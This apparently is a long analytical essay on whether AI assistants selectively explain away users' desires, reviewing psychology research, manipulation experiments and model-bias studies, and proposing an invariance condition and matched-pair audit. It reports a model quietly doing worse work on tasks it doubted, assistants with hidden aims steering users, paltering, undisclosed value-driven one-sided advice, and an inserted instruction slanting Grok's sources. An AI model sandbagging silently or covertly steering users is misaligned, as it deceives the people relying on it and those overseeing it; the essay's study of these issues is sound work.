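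On the whole, they don't. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, a meta-analysis of 23 publications, found that nudges affected behavior somewhat more when people knew about them. *Defaults at Work* cites several studies in which researchers disclosed a nudge's presence, how it worked or what it was for, without significantly weakening it. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports that people went along with digital defaults more often when the disclosure was proactive.

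These results have limits. *Fear of the Light*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, included only two field studies and noted that most of the nudges were defaults. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) challenges on methodological grounds the conclusion that disclosure makes no difference. Many nudges may also have little effect to begin with, which would make it hard to detect whether disclosure weakens them.

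More important for Maya, a person can leave a box ticked without wanting anything for its own sake. Someone may think two dollars for a good cause is fine, and still think so after learning who ticked the box. The source of the disclosure probably matters too. A charity that admits to its own nudge seems candid, whereas the students in Bryan's experiments heard about the food companies from a critic. An assistant that tells Maya about her guilt is like the critic, because it exposes an influence other than its own. This difference could explain why disclosure weakened the food companies' influence but not the ticked box's, although no experiment described here varied who made the disclosure.

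### Asking someone for reasons

An assistant might not need to supply an origin story. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, believing that nobody would collect their answers. The rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

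| | Wrote about the posters | Wrote about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Monet (1 to 9) | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Average rating of the Van Gogh | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Average rating of the balloon cartoon | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Share who took a painting home | 64% | 95% |

About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter phoned the women without knowing which group each had been in. Those who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters, judging by such things as whether they had hung them up and how much they would sell them for.

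Wilson and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people who look for reasons focus on the ones that are easy to put into words. A woman may love a Monet without knowing why. When she looks for reasons, she notices that the subject is a haystack, which is rather boring, and she likes the picture less. Weeks later the haystack no longer seems to matter and her old taste returns, but she has already chosen a picture of a cat instead. In earlier experiments, people who analyzed their reasons also changed their minds about strawberry jams and college courses, and moved away from the opinions of experts or former students. The researchers concede that this alone wouldn't show that anyone chose badly, because people are entitled to like a jam that experts don't, so they used the telephone calls to check whether people were happy with their choices.

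The poster experiment was small. Eight of the 22 women who gave reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one of the other 21, so a few different choices would have changed the result considerably. In several other studies, Wilson and colleagues had also seen people's attitudes shift toward the reasons they gave, so the general pattern is better supported.

The same thing seems to happen with people's feelings about each other. Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993) asked people who were dating to analyze why their relationship was going the way it was, once a week for several weeks. Their attitudes shifted to match the reasons they thought of, so some became happier with the relationship and others less happy. Clive Seligman, Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna (1980) had people complete sentences about why they were with their partner. When the wording drew attention to outside benefits of the relationship,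 people reported less love for their partner.

An assistant may be able to steer someone just by choosing which desires to question. Suppose it asks Maya what draws her to the orchard but never what draws her to the promotion. She may say that the orchard is quiet and near her parents, and find that this sounds like a thin basis for a life, but she has no occasion to judge her reasons for the promotion the same way. This is an inference, because Wilson's team never asked people about one option while leaving its rival alone. Open questions would also be an unreliable way to steer, since some people think of good reasons and grow fonder of what they have. The wording in the 1980 experiment suggests that someone could make the effect more predictable by phrasing the question differently, since "What would you get out of going back?" invites different answers from "What do you love about it?"

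### Why people accept bad origin stories

People are poor at checking whether an origin story about themselves is true. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in 1977. In their abstract, quoted in the blog post *The limits of introspection*, they argue that people explain their own responses using theories they already hold about what tends to cause what, rather than by observing the causes. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

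Ben Newell and David Shanks have since objected that the shoppers may have been right. If people inspected the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer whatever they had seen last, position affected their choice only indirectly, and it would be harsh to fault them for not mentioning it. The objection weakens the claim that people have no access to their reasons, but it doesn't help Maya tell whether guilt caused her wish or only accompanies it.

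People can also defend choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give some of them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, sometimes citing details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked. The researchers called this choice blindness and found it again when shoppers tasted jam and tea. In later work with faces, people who chose a second time tended to favor the face they had been led to think they picked the first time. A false account of what someone wanted can therefore affect what they want next, at least when the choice matters little.

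A vague account can also seem accurate because it fits almost anyone. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then handed each of them a description that was supposedly individual. They all received the same one, taken mostly from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. "Part of you still feels you owe your family something" would fit most people who have left home, so Maya might recognize herself in it whether or not it explains her wish.

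People often miss the true cause of a desire, even when it is visible. *Nudgeability*, a review of research on when nudges work, observes that many people don't spontaneously notice that someone is nudging them. So a person who asks an assistant where a desire came from may have no other explanation to compare with the answer.

### Which stories people resist

People accept some origin stories and reject others, so even an even-handed assistant can weaken some of their desires more than others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found that people rate themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average person, which they called the bias blind spot. Pronin's later work traces this partly to introspection. People judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive, and when they don't find one, they conclude that they are being objective.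 Maya would probably be quicker to believe that a cousin wants to go home out of guilt than to believe it of herself.

People are unlikely to resist debunking equally for every desire. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that people tend to see whatever they themselves consider good in someone as part of that person's "true self". For instance, when participants read about a man with conflicting attitudes toward homosexuality, liberals were more likely than conservatives to see his attraction to men as part of who he really was. Later studies found a similar belief in a good true self in Colombia, Russia and Singapore.

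Participants in these studies were mostly asked about other people, so applying the results to how someone sees her own desires takes some inference. That inference fits Byrnes's suggestion that people treat the motives they are happy with as their own and the rest as intrusions. If Maya is proud of her ambition and slightly embarrassed by her homesickness, she will accept the story that traces her homesickness to guilt and dismiss the one that traces her ambition to her rival, even if the assistant tells her both.

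The findings apply more directly to whoever chooses the stories. An adviser who thinks ambition is healthy will tend to see the promotion as what Maya really wants and the orchard as something her upbringing did to her. That adviser could tell her only about the guilt and sincerely believe no other origin was worth mentioning. A company employee who writes examples of good advice to train a model could leave out the other origins for the same reason.

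### Which desires look easiest to move

The best evidence concerns how familiar people are with what they want. In another of Wilson's experiments, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analyzing their reasons, but well-informed people didn't. So someone who wants to live by the sea after one sunny week there is probably easier to sway than someone who has spent three winters on the coast. Maya has worked in the orchard and managed a team, so she should be fairly hard to sway about either. Someone choosing a first career would have less experience to draw on.

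Desires that a person is already ambivalent about also seem vulnerable to such stories, and a story may work better when somebody else is to blame for the desire. Both ideas are inferences from research on the true self. The junk-food exposé fits the second, but it contained so much else that nobody can say how much the blame contributed.

It may be harder to talk people out of wanting something they enjoy every day, because each new experience gives them another reason to want it. The Spanish students still found junk food tasty. Maya experiences what she likes about managing people every day at work, but she lives in the city and doesn't get the same daily reminder that she loves grafting trees. Her desire for the orchard is therefore at a disadvantage before the assistant tells her anything.

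How long a change lasts may matter less for large decisions than for small ones. A boy who gives up chips for a week and then goes back to them loses little. The women in the poster experiment seem to have recovered their old tastes too, but only after they had made their choice. If Maya's doubts about the orchard last a month, and her employer wants an answer about the promotion within two weeks, she will have accepted the promotion before her doubts fade.

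## Can current AI systems do this, and is there evidence that they do?

An assistant might be able to talk Maya out of the orchard even if no assistant on the market tends to do this. There is fairly good evidence that models can steer people, though most of it comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to do so. The evidence that models challenge some wishes more than others without such instructions is newer and less direct.

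### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants talked through hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were poor ways of coping, such as withdrawing or blaming oneself. One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of moving people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

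In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the second assistant and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 61% of cases with the second assistant and either 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). Adding the strategies made almost no difference to how often people switched, so an operator without expertise in psychology may only need to tell the model in a sentence what to aim for. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, and in the emotional scenarios fewer than one in ten mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive.

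*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,035 people chose an everyday question and discussed it with GPT-4o. One question, close to Maya's, was whether to spend more time on a career to earn more money or to improve one's quality of life. The hidden incentive was productivity, and the researchers measured how far people came to agree that overworking can improve life outcomes. Across all topics, an assistant with a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a person's belief would shift in the harmful direction.

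The researchers' list of manipulative tactics includes gaslighting, illustrated by the question "Are you sure that's really what you want?" A good friend might ask the same thing, which may partly explain why existing methods for detecting manipulation in text did so badly here. Shen and colleagues applied four of these methods to the conversations. Of the resulting scores, only an overall rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and that relation was weak.

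The assistants in both experiments were free to lie, as were those in a 2025 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues. In that experiment, which had 1,192 participants, deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. None of the three experiments shows what an assistant could do with true statements alone.

### Steering with accurate claims

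One experiment included a version that limited the model to accurate claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
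|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

The instruction to be accurate seems to have worked. A second AI system scored the model's claims at about 90 out of 100 for accuracy, whichever side the model was arguing. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief in the theory still rose on average. Costello and colleagues call the model's behavior paltering, since it could still stress suggestive facts and leave out their context.

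A rule of accuracy may remove most of the danger for conspiracy theories, because most of the true facts about them count against them. But there are true and unflattering things to say about both of Maya's wishes, so the last column of the table is a better guide to her case. In that column, the rule barely reduced the model's persuasiveness. The comparison is imperfect, because doubting a theory about the Kennedy assassination is very different from giving up a plan for one's life.

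After the model in the experiment had promoted a theory, another AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one, and in the first two versions of the experiment belief in the theory fell below its starting level. This remedy wouldn't help Maya much, because the reply about guilt contains no false claim to rebut. Somebody would have to know about the rivalry and bring it up.

Models may also palter when nobody tells them to persuade. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, treats paltering as one of several ways models show indifference to the truth. The researchers found that training on human feedback made such behavior worse overall, and that prompting a model to reason step by step increased paltering in particular.

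### What memory adds

An assistant has to know about Maya's guilt before it can tell her that guilt is why she wants the orchard. Without a record of earlier conversations, it could only offer an explanation that would fit most people who have left home. If it has a record, it can remind her of the evening she wrote that her father's back was bad and that nobody else could do the pruning. It can also connect remarks that she never connected herself. For example, she might have mentioned her classmate's new job when she wanted help with a note of congratulation, then asked about management courses four days later. The timing doesn't prove that one led to the other, but it makes the story much more convincing than a general remark about ambition.

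Research on personalized persuasion has mostly used less detailed personal information than selective debunking would use. Shen and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, tailoring messages to people's psychological traits made them more persuasive in areas such as health and shopping, but targeting political messages at individuals produced only mixed gains over generic messages that were already persuasive. In their own experiment, participants filled in questionnaires about their personality, moral values and life goals. The researchers later asked several models to predict how far each person's belief would move, and adding the questionnaire answers barely helped. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.46 when it saw only the conversation and the person's starting belief, and at 0.45 when it also saw the answers.

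I wouldn't be right to take this as reassurance about memory, and neither would Maya.

 A personality score says little about why someone wants an orchard, whereas months of her own messages may say a great deal.

An assistant's memory can also make its answers selective. Suppose the assistant keeps only short notes on what Maya writes. If one note reads "feels guilty about leaving the family orchard" and no note mentions the classmate, she will get a one-sided answer even if the assistant tells her everything it has on record. The selection between her two wishes would have happened months earlier, when the system saved its notes.

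### When people can see the aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist steering better when they can see it. Its 488 participants sought advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labeled the tactics in each reply and named the hidden incentive they might serve. People without this help moved 15.3 points toward the assistant's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people who had it.

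However, the assistant itself supplied the labels. It had to plan each reply before writing it, and the interface took the tactic from that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Selective debunking would probably be even harder to label, because a gentle remark about guilt needn't contain any tactic.

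Naming the aim might carry over better. If Maya saw "this service earns a fee when you accept an offer" next to the remark about guilt, she might wonder what the assistant had left out. But the experiment tested the labels and the stated aim together, so it can't show the effect of stating the aim alone. Even with the labels, people challenged the assistant's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and about 40% of their messages showed no resistance.

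### Does advice depend on what the model favors?

The closest evidence that models treat comparable views unequally comes from Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?* They asked six models 220 questions with no agreed answer. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, software and etiquette (for example, whether an adults-only wedding is acceptable).

The researchers first made each model pick a side on each question several times and treated its usual choice as its position. Then, in fresh conversations, a user said they had been asked the question, leaned toward one side and wanted help thinking it through. Each model got every question six times, three times with the user leaning toward each side. Replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned the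 same way as the model.

In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view of its own. The models differed a good deal, both in how often they criticized and in how open they were about it:

| Model | Replies that one-sidedly criticized the user's position | Share of those that disclosed the model's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
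| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

When the researchers asked for the strongest case for a given side, all six models argued it at nearly full strength, even when they had picked a different side. So any of them could presumably argue well against the orchard or against the promotion. The question is which case they would give Maya if she hadn't asked for one.

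For the three models whose internal activity they could inspect, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical readout, to detect from that activity whether the model agreed with the user. On public policy, Ministral followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet the probe was still 88% accurate at identifying which side the model itself would pick, compared with a baseline of 53%. The researchers then pushed the internal activity in the direction of the opposite view. In two of the three models this reversed the advice, while replies to requests for a one-sided argument hardly changed. This is good evidence that, at least in those two models, the model's own position helped cause the lopsided advice.

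Candor might explain part of the gap, since a model will criticize a position with more weaknesses more often and also reject it when forced to choose. Pradhan and colleagues don't claim that a model should always follow the user. The models' silence about their own views is harder to defend, because it looks much like the selective emphasis that OpenAI's Model Spec forbids. The measurements are also limited, because AI systems did all the scoring, with no human ratings to check them against, and each type of request had only one wording.

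*Value Leakage* covers similar ground.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues say a model leaks its values when they influence an answer against the user's stated or implied preferences. They compare models' answers across sets of related prompts and use these comparisons to attribute values that favor Anthropic to its Claude models. They caution that inferring values this way can go wrong, and that finding no difference between the answers wouldn't prove much, since the model might have no preference between the outcomes.

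### Which wishes models seem to favor

If models do lean, one study suggests which way. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between the two options in each of 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. All three tended to prefer options that stood for exploration and growth over those that stood for benevolence and connection.

One dilemma was whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the value behind each option, and it labeled moving "fulfillment" and staying "stability". A model that classified Maya's choice in these terms might well favor the promotion. But the orchard could count as growth too, if the model treated it as leaving a safe job to run a business. The models gave their choices without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have questioned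 anyone's motives.

AI systems may also lean toward leaving things as they are. In October 2026, news reports said that a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications* had found that six chatbots favored existing policies over new ones. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote policy dilemmas in two versions that differed only in which option was already in place. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would slightly reduce emissions savings. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already policy. Overall, the chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new.

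Going home would be a bigger change for Maya than a promotion, so a habit like this would make a chatbot less likely to favor the orchard. It isn't clear that the habit extends to personal decisions, because the same researchers found no clear sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) quotes Wynes as saying that favoring the status quo might be good in some areas, such as proven medical advice.

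Models also seem to favor their makers' line of work. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked suggestions about what to study, which careers to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when it did. That could be sensible advice, so the researchers also had the models estimate salaries. Changing an ordinary job title to an AI-related one, and nothing else, raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. An inflated salary estimate is a factual error about means, unlike anything Maya's assistant told her. But it would make AI jobs look better than the alternatives, and a user would have little reason to suspect it.

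Leanings like these may be hard to remove by asking a model to be fair. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences among sources sometimes completely override the sources' content, and that simple prompts often fail to correct this. A leaning can also affect what people do without being intended. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive.

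### Slant by instruction

Developers can also change a chatbot's slant with a line of text. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and said that an employee had added the line without approval and that the company had removed it.

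Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change, this time an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed almost at once because the replies were plainly out of place. The February instruction was closer to selective debunking because it only made Grok leave out those sources, and someone reading the answer would have seen nothing odd.

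xAI said that neither change was company policy, so these cases show how easy it is to impose a slant, but not how often companies choose to. A model's own disapproval can also have hidden effects. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work, without saying so, on some tasks it had ethical doubts about. This case involved the model's effort rather than its advice, but the people who gave it the tasks couldn't tell from what it said that they weren't getting its best work.

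### From opinions to desires

None of the studies described here counted how often a model explains where a user's desire came from, or compared that rate between desires the model favors and desires it disfavors. Pradhan and colleagues came closest, but they measured criticism of any kind, and a model that disfavored the orchard could criticize it by talking about frost and debt without mentioning guilt. Their questions were also mostly about what is right or sensible, not about what someone wants for its own sake.

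It would still be a little surprising if models that criticize opposing views almost three times as often were perfectly even-handed about the origins of desires. When someone asks for help understanding what they want, a story about where the want came from is one of the most natural criticisms to offer. If the tendency carries over, the gap could be smaller than the one for opinions, or confined to certain models or subjects. Pradhan and colleagues found that every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy.

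Current models also have a strong tendency to agree with users, which works against debunking their desires. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which models were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a person's existing point of view when giving advice, and people preferred the models that did so. An assistant trained to please would be slow to tell a user who is set on going home that the wish is only guilt. But Maya wants both lives and has asked which wish to trust, so an agreeable assistant has no clear view of hers to agree with, and its own leaning may matter more.

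## What would even-handedness require, and how could it be tested?

Showing that an assistant is biased when it explains Maya's wishes requires some idea of what even-handedness is. Even-handedness can't mean treating every wish alike, because wishes have different histories.

Suppose two women each want to move abroad to live with a man they met online. Ines has visited her partner six times and knows his parents. Rosa has never met hers, and the messages she pastes into the chat match a script that fraudsters have used on other people almost word for word. Both women want that life for its own sake. A good assistant would tell Rosa where her feelings came from, but it would have no such explanation to give Ines.

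### Five candidate standards

Equal frequency, the easiest standard to check, requires the assistant to bring up origins as often for one kind of desire as for another. Rosa's case shows the problem with this standard. If scams prompted 10% of the wishes in one group and 2% in another, an assistant that caught every scam and raised no false alarms would bring up origins five times as often in the first group. It would fail the test, while an assistant that questioned a random 6% of the wishes in each group would pass.

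Equal depth means that the assistant examines each desire it discusses with the same care. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test on political topics in which a model scores badly if it defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the opposing one in bullet points. The same comparison would identify an assistant that analyzed Maya's guilt at length and gave her rivalry half a sentence. But if Maya has mentioned her father's back forty times and her classmate twice, the assistant would have to guess to write as much about the rivalry as about the guilt.

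A better rule would require equally good evidence before suggesting any cause. For example, an assistant might name a cause only when it thinks the cause is more likely than not to be real. It would then tell Rosa about the script but suggest no cause to Ines. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists breaking this rule as one of 38 techniques of covert political bias. The paper calls it asymmetric skepticism, which means demanding rigor and caveats for one side's claims while taking the other side's at face value. But the rule doesn't cover which causes the assistant looks for. An assistant could search Maya's old messages for signs of guilt, but never for signs of rivalry, and still apply the same threshold to whatever it finds.

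Another standard requires the assistant to tell vindicating stories alongside discrediting ones. Maya would hear about the grafting as well as the guilt, and about her year as a manager as well as the rivalry. Applying this rule in every case would be cruel to Rosa, because her correspondent's letters are charming and the assistant would have to say so. A sensible version requires the assistant to look for a vindicating story but to tell it only if it is true and matters to the decision.

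Finally, even-handedness depends on which desires the assistant examines at all. It might treat the orchard and the promotion fairly, yet never ask why Maya now wants to spend every evening talking to it. That wish has a history too, perhaps a lonely first winter in the city and an app that congratulated her for logging on ten days running. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimizing replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on site that does users no good. Any test of even-handedness should include wishes to keep using the product, to pay for a better version, or to do whatever earns the operator a fee, because a company has the most reason to leave those wishes unexamined.

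### The invariance condition

Most of what is right in these standards fits into one condition on procedure. Given the same kind of origin and the same request, the assistant's handling of origins should not depend on what the desire is for. In symbols:

P(*D* | *o*, *r*, *c*) = P(*D* | *o*, *r*, *c′*)

Here *D* is how the assistant handles a desire's origin: whether it mentions the origin, in what tone, on what evidence and with which vindicating facts. The features of the origin are *o*, such as the kind of cause, the strength of the evidence for it, and how much the person has since experienced what they want. The request is *r*, and *c* and *c′* are the objects of two comparable desires. The condition uses probabilities because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

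Rosa and Ines differ in *o*, so the assistant may treat them differently. Maya's two wishes have about equally doubtful origins and equally good evidence behind them. If the assistant would bring up the guilt in 30% of such conversations, it should bring up the rivalry in about 30% too.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, propose something similar for politics. They argue that nobody can be truly neutral, since even the view midway between left and right is a political position. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approximate it. Under one of these, uniform neutrality, a system responds in much the same way whoever is asking and whichever side the topic belongs to. Asked how it feels about Trump, it should express much the same sentiment as it would about Obama. OpenAI's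 *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states a related principle, that a model's objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant".

According to Fisher and colleagues, the main drawback of uniform neutrality is that it conflicts with personalization. The invariance condition avoids most of that conflict, because the assistant may use everything it knows about how Maya came to want something. Some of their other approximations of neutrality would work less well for desires. Refusing to discuss origins would leave Rosa without a warning. Mirroring the user's own bias would reflect Maya's current mood back to her. A market of assistants with different biases would protect only people who consult several.

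The condition doesn't specify how often an assistant should discuss origins. An assistant that never discussed them would satisfy it, and so would one that dismissed every wish. Phan and colleagues faced the same problem in politics. A uniformly cautious model can treat both sides alike and help neither, so they score helpfulness separately. For origins, an additional rule might have the assistant answer fully when asked, and raise the subject itself when the evidence is strong and the person would probably want to know before deciding.

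### Comparable desires, proxies and false balance

The choice of which desires to compare can determine the result. Among their 50 pairs, Phan and colleagues compare Islam with Christianity and gun control with Second Amendment rights, but also empathy with logic and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. Someone who thinks logic deserves more praise than empathy won't see it as bias when logic gets more. People could likewise object that an assistant should ask harder questions about wanting an orchard than about wanting a promotion, because the orchard is riskier.

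The condition needs less agreement than this suggests. The two desires must be alike in their origins and in whatever else bears on whether to raise those origins, but they don't have to be equally wise. If risk is a good reason to ask more questions about one desire, it should also be a good reason to ask more about a desire for a risky promotion, and an auditor can write that test case. Some disputes would remain, so an auditor can publish the result for every pair and let critics exclude the pairs they reject and check the results for the rest.

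Proxies are a harder problem, because a rule that refers only to the origins of desires can still track what the desires are for. Suppose an assistant questions any wish that began before the age of eighteen. It would question most wishes to go home, keep a parent's faith or carry on a family trade, but almost no wishes for a promotion. If the age at which a wish began counts as an origin feature, the assistant satisfies the condition while steering people away from home.

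So each feature on the list needs a justification that doesn't depend on which desires have it. The feature should make it more likely that the person believes something false about what they want, has never tried it, or cares more about something that conflicts with it. Beginning in childhood doesn't by itself make any of these more likely, since the person may have had twenty years to test the desire.

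*Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) offers a way to look for proxies by testing each situation in three forms. One names the groups involved, one replaces the names with descriptions of roles, and one supplies explicit evidence for or against an explanation. In one example, a Black or a White employee keeps getting interrupted in meetings, and the second form instead describes an employee whose authority others accept less readily. In 12 of 32 sets of prompts for one model and 11 for another, a difference looked less solid after these changes.

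An auditor could do the same with Maya by replacing "the orchard" with "a kind of work she did for several summers and enjoyed". If the AI then treats her wishes alike, the word "orchard" was probably responsible for the difference. If it still treats them differently, a remaining feature is responsible, and people can argue about whether that feature is a fair reason to do so.

Balance can also go wrong by treating unequal things as equal. Fisher and colleagues asked several models about statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought these questions deserved direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented a range of viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns against false neutrality, using the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which a model should answer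 with a clear yes. The invariance condition doesn't call for false balance, because a fraudster's script and six visits are different origins for a want. But a developer that trained a model only on pairs of cases whose answers should match might end up with a model that hedged when it answered Rosa.

### If the assistant doubts everything equally

If Maya hears about both the guilt and the rivalry, but hears no origin story that supports either wish, she may come to trust neither. She would then probably keep her present job and renew her lease, so doubting both changes equally favors the life she already has. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about politics, where taking no position implicitly favors the stronger side. A fair assistant would therefore have to treat staying put as a third option and examine its origins too, which may be no more than inertia.

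The assistant could also talk less about where wishes come from. Most wishes don't need an origin story, and a person who hears a discrediting one for every wish may stop wanting to pursue any of them. That would be harmful even if the assistant didn't favor some wishes over others.

### Desires to hurt someone

Equally bitter divorces might leave one man wanting to restore a wooden boat and another wanting to humiliate his ex-wife in front of their children. Many people would want the assistant to ask the second man where his wish came from, and few would care whether it asked the first. The invariance condition, read strictly, forbids the assistant from questioning one man and not the other.

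A developer could also require two desires to have similar potential for harm before counting them as comparable. This would preserve the condition in principle, but "harm" can be interpreted broadly. A developer that thought ambition ruined people's health could use the same requirement to justify debunking the desire for a promotion.

A safer approach is to disclose the asymmetry. The developer would publish a short list of desires that its assistant questions more than others, such as wishes to hurt somebody, and the assistant would mention the list whenever it applied it. People could then see the exceptions and argue about them, which they can't do if the asymmetry is hidden.

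Declaring a bias doesn't stop it from influencing people, however. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know the models are biased. A published list of disfavored careers would still be a way of steering people. The exception for harm is easier to defend because what the man does affects his ex-wife, whatever his reasons, while nobody needs protection from Maya's promotion.

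In many such cases, the assistant doesn't need to say where the desire came from. It can tell the man that it won't help him humiliate anyone, and explain why. That is more honest than suggesting he wants to only because of how his father treated his mother.

### Is any telling neutral?

Even a scrupulous assistant has to put an origin story into words, and the wording has effects apart from the facts it conveys. This is a problem for Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which was supposed to let only facts and logic influence a desire.

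The philosopher J. David Velleman objected, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), that people can't take in a fact without representing it in some particular way, and that different representations of the same fact can move them differently. For example, Maya's father now prunes alone. An assistant could tell her how many trees he has to get through, or it could describe a man of seventy on a ladder in January. She may think of hiring someone to help him if she hears the number, but book a train if she pictures the ladder. Both descriptions are accurate, and Brandt's test has no definite result for her wish until somebody chooses between them.

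Brandt's account of relevance doesn't help with the choice. He counted information as relevant if having it in mind would affect what the person wants. On that account, the ladder is relevant because it affects what she wants, but a manipulator would choose it for the same reason.

Requiring a desire to survive many different descriptions would not fix the test, because almost any desire wavers under some description and hardly any would pass. Averaging the results would require deciding how much each description should count, which raises the same problem again.

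If Velleman is right, no telling is neutral, but a comparison between two tellings can still be fair. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy can still show which of two people is heavier. Similarly, an auditor who doesn't know how vividly an assistant should describe guilt can still notice that it describes guilt vividly and mentions rivalry only in passing.

This works less well when a style suits one wish better than another. Pictures add more to the appeal of an orchard in blossom than to that of a budget meeting, so an assistant that always used them could satisfy the invariance condition and still favor the orchard. The condition limits what the assistant does but can't guarantee equal effects. Fisher and colleagues give a reason to settle for a condition like this: the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully discern another's intent, so neither is a reliable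 test of neutrality.

### An audit with matched pairs

An auditor could test the condition with matched pairs, which are prompts that differ only in which of two comparable desires the user expresses. Each test would start from saved notes about an invented user, because an assistant that knows nothing about a person's past has little to disclose. For Maya, the notes could come in four versions:

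| Origin in the notes | She wants the orchard | She wants the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Her father is struggling without her help | The manager who trained her is struggling without a deputy |
| Rivalry | A cousin she competes with has taken over a farm | A classmate she competes with has become a manager |

The two cases in each row give the same origin, with small changes to fit the wish. Guilt appears on both sides, so a difference between the wishes would not be explained by guilt being a worse motive than rivalry or easier to spot. If the assistant questions the orchard wish more often in both rows, it is most likely responding to the wish rather than its origin.

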